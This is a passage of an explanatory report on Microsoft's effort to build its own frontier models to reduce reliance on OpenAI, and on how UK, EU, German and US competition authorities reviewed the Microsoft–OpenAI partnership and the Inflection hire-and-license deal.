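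At first Suleyman's division could not try to match OpenAI's best models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. A week after the October 2025 agreement lifted the ban, he announced a "superintelligence" team that would build Microsoft's own frontier models.

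Suleyman told the FT in February 2026 that Microsoft wanted "true self-sufficiency" and had to develop its own foundation models "at the absolute frontier", with gigawatts of computing power. OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* summarizes the interview. He had already told Fortune in November that a "self-sufficiency effort" had been under way for about a year and would take several years.

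In March 2026, two years after Suleyman joined, Microsoft moved Copilot and its consumer apps to another executive, Jacob Andreou, who reports directly to Nadella. Suleyman no longer ran the products Nadella had hired him to lead. He kept the superintelligence team, and his job was to build models that might replace OpenAI's.

### Whether Microsoft depends less on OpenAI

The new models have improved quickly. In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing power to train. Business Insider reported his remarks, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

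His public statement a month later was more modest. On a test that OpenAI had proposed as a common benchmark, Microsoft's model scored 0.819, which he described as "in the same ballpark" as the GPT-5.6 base model, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. The test measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's newest models did better, scoring below 0.8. A base model also needs further training before it becomes a useful assistant.

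Microsoft's finished models compete mainly on price. By Microsoft's own comparisons in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026), its MAI Code 2 model has 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about two-fifths of OpenAI's price. That saving is useful to Microsoft, which runs coding assistants for millions of people and had already built an earlier, lighter coding model into GitHub Copilot (Microsoft AI, 2026).

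Replacing OpenAI throughout Microsoft's products is a bigger job. Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* noted that OpenAI's models still powered core Microsoft features when Suleyman spoke to the FT. Copilot was still using them in October. The claim that MAI-Base-2 had beaten OpenAI's model also depended on the relationship, since Suleyman told staff that the comparison used technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's systems.

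It is also hard to credit the Inflection hire with the progress Microsoft has made. For the first 19 months, the contract, rather than a shortage of talent, limited what Microsoft could train. By the time that limit ended, Suleyman's team included researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Inflection. Microsoft has also spread its risk by working with other suppliers. It invested in the French developer Mistral a month before the Inflection deal, and in November 2025 pledged up to $5bn to Anthropic, whose models compete with OpenAI's.

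The hire gave Microsoft leaders who had built large models before and a team ready to expand once the contract allowed it. It also made a future without OpenAI more plausible, which gives Microsoft some leverage in negotiations. But Microsoft does not publish how many Copilot requests its own models handle, and OpenAI remains one of its largest customers, which in-house models cannot change. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, so it has about six years to finish replacing them.

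## How competition authorities judged the two deals

Microsoft had bought neither company outright, so competition authorities first had to work out whether merger law covered the deals. Only the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went on to decide whether either deal harmed competition, and it found that the Inflection hire did not.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft and Inflection |
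|---|---|---|
| UK | No new merger, so no review of its effects | A merger, cleared in September 2024 |
| EU | No lasting control, so no merger review | A merger, but no decision on its effects |
| Germany | Influence since 2019 or 2021, but no duty to notify | A merger, but too little German business to review |
| US | Covered by a study that reached no verdict | A reported investigation with no known outcome |

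### What a merger authority has to decide

A merger authority must establish that it has the power to review a deal before it can assess whether the deal harms competition. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has that power if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation". Two "enterprises" must come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so it does not have to be a whole company. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two businesses must together account for at least 25% of the supply or purchase of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act on a completed deal.

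UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing its plans. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a legal majority, and a controlling interest is outright legal control. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that moving up a level creates a new merger.

If the deal qualifies, the CMA asks whether it substantially lessens competition. A company that no longer faces a particular rival might charge more, let quality slip or put less effort into new products. At the first stage, the CMA needs only a realistic prospect of such harm to open a longer investigation.

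### How hiring a team became a merger

The CMA asked for comments on the Inflection deal in April 2024 and cleared it on 4 September, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Microsoft argued that there was nothing to review, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It said that employees had resigned individually and accepted separate offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues also joined, and that Inflection still owned Pi and its models and could do what it liked with them. Microsoft said it had acquired only "bare assets", which any company can get by recruiting people and buying equipment.

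UK law excludes bare assets from merger control, because otherwise a company that grew by recruiting might need merger approval. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, the test is whether the buyer gets more from the assets together than it could have by acquiring them separately, because an existing business had already combined them. The CMA also looks for economic continuity, meaning that some of the old business's activity continues under the buyer.

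The CMA found both. Microsoft had obtained a team that it could immediately assign to Copilot, with shared know-how, established projects and a plan for consumer AI products. AI models become outdated quickly, so the people who develop them are the core of the business. The team and its know-how would have been enough on their own, and the licence to Inflection's technology strengthened the case. Inflection had lost so many staff that Microsoft agreed to provide technical support using people it had just hired.

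Microsoft's description of individuals changing jobs was also hard to reconcile with the contracts. The job offers were conditional on an agreement in which Inflection and its shareholders waived their claims, so the two companies had in effect negotiated the move of a team.

The CMA also found that Microsoft had acquired access to computing clusters, but it did not need this finding for its conclusion and left the details out of the published text. If Inflection had been using these clusters, it is wrong to assume that none of Inflection's chips went to Microsoft.

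The deal still had to pass a size test, and Inflection's UK turnover was too small. The CMA instead applied a 25% share test to UK visits to 14 chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had no more than 5% each, or 10% at most together. The deal passed on this measure only because the CMA added ChatGPT's 60–70% to Microsoft's share, on the grounds that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. Without the OpenAI partnership, the CMA would have needed another measure to claim jurisdiction over the Inflection deal, though the law gives it wide discretion to choose one.

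Microsoft objected that website visits miss people who use chatbots through apps or inside other software. This is a weakness in the measure, but the number of people missed would have had to be very large to bring ChatGPT's share below 25%.

### Why the CMA cleared the Inflection deal

The CMA examined the global markets for consumer chatbots and for foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots and other AI products run on. It read internal documents from both companies, questioned competitors and potential customers, and spoke to some of Inflection's investors. Suleyman gave officials a "teach-in" on the business.

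Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits, far behind the ninth. Its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024, while that of many competitors rose substantially. Microsoft regularly tracked other developers in its documents but seldom mentioned Inflection, and several competitors knew too little about Pi to assess it. Inflection regarded emotional intelligence as Pi's main advantage, but nobody had an objective way to measure it, and competitors named several other chatbots with similar abilities. The CMA concluded that competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if users came to value them.

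Inflection's plan to sell foundation models to businesses had barely started. None of the potential customers that had dealt with it identified a feature that made its models more attractive than those of established suppliers.

This is good evidence that Microsoft did not remove a strong competitor. It is harder to show that Inflection would never have become one, especially since two competitors named its managers and engineers, whom Microsoft hired, among its main strengths. The CMA considered whether Inflection could have become a strong competitor but thought it would have kept struggling to carry out its plans.

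The review dealt with competition for users and customers. It did not test whether the hire reduced competition for AI researchers. That concern is closer to the subject of *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, a paper by Bar-Isaac and colleagues that the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025) cites. Monopsony is market power held by buyers, who in a labour market are the employers.

### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was not a new merger

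The CMA spent nearly all of its 15-month OpenAI inquiry working out whether there was a merger to review, and it never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition. It invited comments on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it formally launched the merger inquiry only the day before it announced its decision on 5 March 2025.

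Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but by 2023 the CMA was too late to review how it had acquired that influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that officials had not thought the original $1bn investment worth investigating because AI was less developed and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its much larger investment in February 2023, but they decided that its level of control had not changed. The CMA could still review whether Microsoft had since gone from material influence to de facto control, and Microsoft's part in Altman's return gave it a reason to do so.

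The CMA found that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in those events. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and the staff who threatened to resign had also put pressure on the board. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors, but the CMA did not consider Microsoft's role decisive. The published decision omits the evidence for that conclusion. Text messages from the 2026 trial show Microsoft's executives flatly rejecting two candidates, which confirms that the company had a say in the appointments but not that it had the final say.

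Microsoft's formal rights were weaker than one might expect from its investment. The CMA found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreement contained no such right. Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, during the inquiry. The FT reported that month that Apple, which had been expected to take a similar role, would not do so either. The observer seat had given Microsoft a view into a board that had recently taken it by surprise, and the CMA treated the loss of the seat as one sign that Microsoft's influence had limits.

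Microsoft had more leverage as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing. It could put significant pressure on the company, and the arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with firms that used other clouds. In January 2025 the companies changed the contract to give Microsoft a right of first refusal on most new computing capacity instead of exclusivity, and to let OpenAI build more capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100bn on data centres.

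The CMA said it relied particularly on these changes in finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The case must have been closer a year earlier, though the CMA did not say it would have reached the opposite conclusion then. OpenAI's demand for computing gave the companies a commercial reason to change the contract. The change also helped Microsoft, which told the CMA that month that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier in practice.

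During the CMA's inquiry, OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, which are not named in the published text, and giving examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. OpenAI was by then discussing a restructuring that would need Microsoft's approval, so it had a reason to emphasise the pressure. But the CMA had also seen internal documents from both companies that pointed to considerable influence.

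There was also evidence of OpenAI's independence. It had raised $6.6bn in October 2024 and arranged a $4.4bn credit line with banks. It had made a deal with Apple and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers. In 2023, however, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a collaboration involving a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA settled on "a high degree of material influence", so it did not regard Microsoft as just another investor.

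The CMA's decision cites FT reporting indirectly, in a footnote to its discussion of how uncertain OpenAI's future ownership was. The footnote links to Bloomberg's summary of an FT report that SoftBank might invest up to $25bn.

The Inflection deal qualified for review, although Microsoft had committed about 20 times as much money to OpenAI, because merger law requires a change of control, which the size of an investment does not establish. Inflection's team moved to Microsoft in a single step in March 2024, and the CMA ruled before its extended deadline. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI began in 2019 and grew gradually, and the CMA could not identify a point at which it had become control. A large company can therefore gain a lot of influence without a merger review if it invests early, while its partner is too small to attract attention.

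Joel Bamford, the CMA's mergers director, warned that the outcome was a matter of jurisdiction and not a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Foxglove, a digital-rights group, said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", citing the government's call for regulators to support growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The legal reasoning makes sense without political pressure as an explanation, although so much of the evidence is redacted that outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. The decision also covered the partnership only "in its current form", before Microsoft exchanged its profit rights for a stake of about 27%.

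### The EU and Germany

EU merger rules apply only when a company acquires control of another, so the material influence Microsoft admitted to in the UK was not enough. Fortune (2024) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission would not open a formal merger investigation into the OpenAI partnership. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, confirmed that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but said "the story is not over", according to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*. The Commission turned to exclusivity clauses in the contract, most of which the companies have since removed.

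The Inflection deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, but seven member states asked the Commission to review it under a procedure that lets national authorities refer deals to it. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Cleary Gottlieb (2024), the law firm that represented Illumina, describes the case, which concerned Illumina's $8bn purchase of Grail.

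All seven countries withdrew their requests, according to the Commission's statement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted. The Commission took no decision. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that the Commission still called the deal a "concentration", the EU term for a merger, because it had changed the structure of the market.

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, had made one of the requests because it feared Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. The ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* reports that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time. The CMA found little growth in early 2024, but the two authorities could both be right if they were describing different periods. The ACM now wants a "call-in power" that would let it select potentially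 harmful deals below the usual thresholds and refer them to the Commission if their effects reach across Europe.

Germany can review deals that give one company a material competitive influence over another. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI did not have substantial business in Germany until 2023, and the authority found that the relationship had not later deepened in a way that required notification. The authority could review the partnership again if Microsoft's influence increases, according to its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*.

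The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) called the Inflection deal a de facto takeover. The deal's value exceeded the €400m threshold that Germany uses to review expensive purchases of companies with little revenue, but the amount of German business was again too small, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users there. The authority had not previously thought it could address this kind of hiring under merger law, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog. LexBlog describes a possible reform that would let the authority consider a target's likely future activities in Germany as well as its current ones.

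### The United States

The FTC studied the OpenAI partnership without ruling on it. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to supply information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a report a year later, FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud suppliers and could limit other developers' access to computing and engineers. They also noted that the cloud companies received sensitive technical and financial information. The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 5–0 to publish the report.

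Two commissioners objected to the report's warnings about the future. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that the study covered only three partnerships and did not analyse their effect on competition. This criticism is fair, and it also means the report did not clear the partnerships.

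The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating the Inflection deal, according to LexBlog. The FTC has not announced a result. In January 2026 FTC chair Ferguson told Bloomberg Television that the agency was beginning to examine such deals to make sure companies were not trying to get around merger review. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that no authority had yet unwound one.

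### Whether hire-and-license deals should face review

After the Inflection deal, Amazon struck a similar deal with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Nvidia with Groq, while Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive and bought 49% of the company. Some of these deals were far larger than Microsoft's. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, quotes Forbes's description of the Groq deal as "a merger without the paperwork".

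The main complaint is that authorities may not hear about these deals in time. In 2026 US companies generally had to notify the government of mergers worth more than $133.9m, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). A $650m purchase of Inflection would have been far above that threshold. Companies often assume that hiring people and licensing technology does not require notification, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office, a group of senators urged US authorities not to let companies "avoid the typical reviews".

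The usual defence is that the deals rescue start-ups that cannot pay for the next generation of models. According to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Inflection used Microsoft's fee to pay off investors, and investors who expect to recover their money are more willing to fund new companies. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring was part of a competitive labour market and gave examples of AI teams that had left established companies for start-ups that became strong competitors.

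This is a better argument for allowing the deals than for exempting them from review. An ordinary acquisition also repays investors, and authorities can still examine it before it closes. Uncertainty is the more serious objection to review. The CMA says no particular combination of staff and assets makes an enterprise, so a company hiring ten people from a struggling start-up may not know whether it needs approval. A clear threshold, based on the share of staff who move and the amount paid, would remove much of this uncertainty.

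Advance notice is especially useful when the main asset is a team, because an authority can hardly order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a subsidiary. By the time the CMA cleared the Inflection deal, Suleyman had been running Microsoft's consumer AI business for more than five months.

Mark Meador, a commissioner at the US FTC, said in January 2026 that the agency could examine talent deals even when the companies had not filed for review, Bloomberg Law reported. Structuring a deal to avoid a required filing breaks the rules, though the intention may be hard to prove. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting these deals before they closed and was still studying whether its powers were sufficient.
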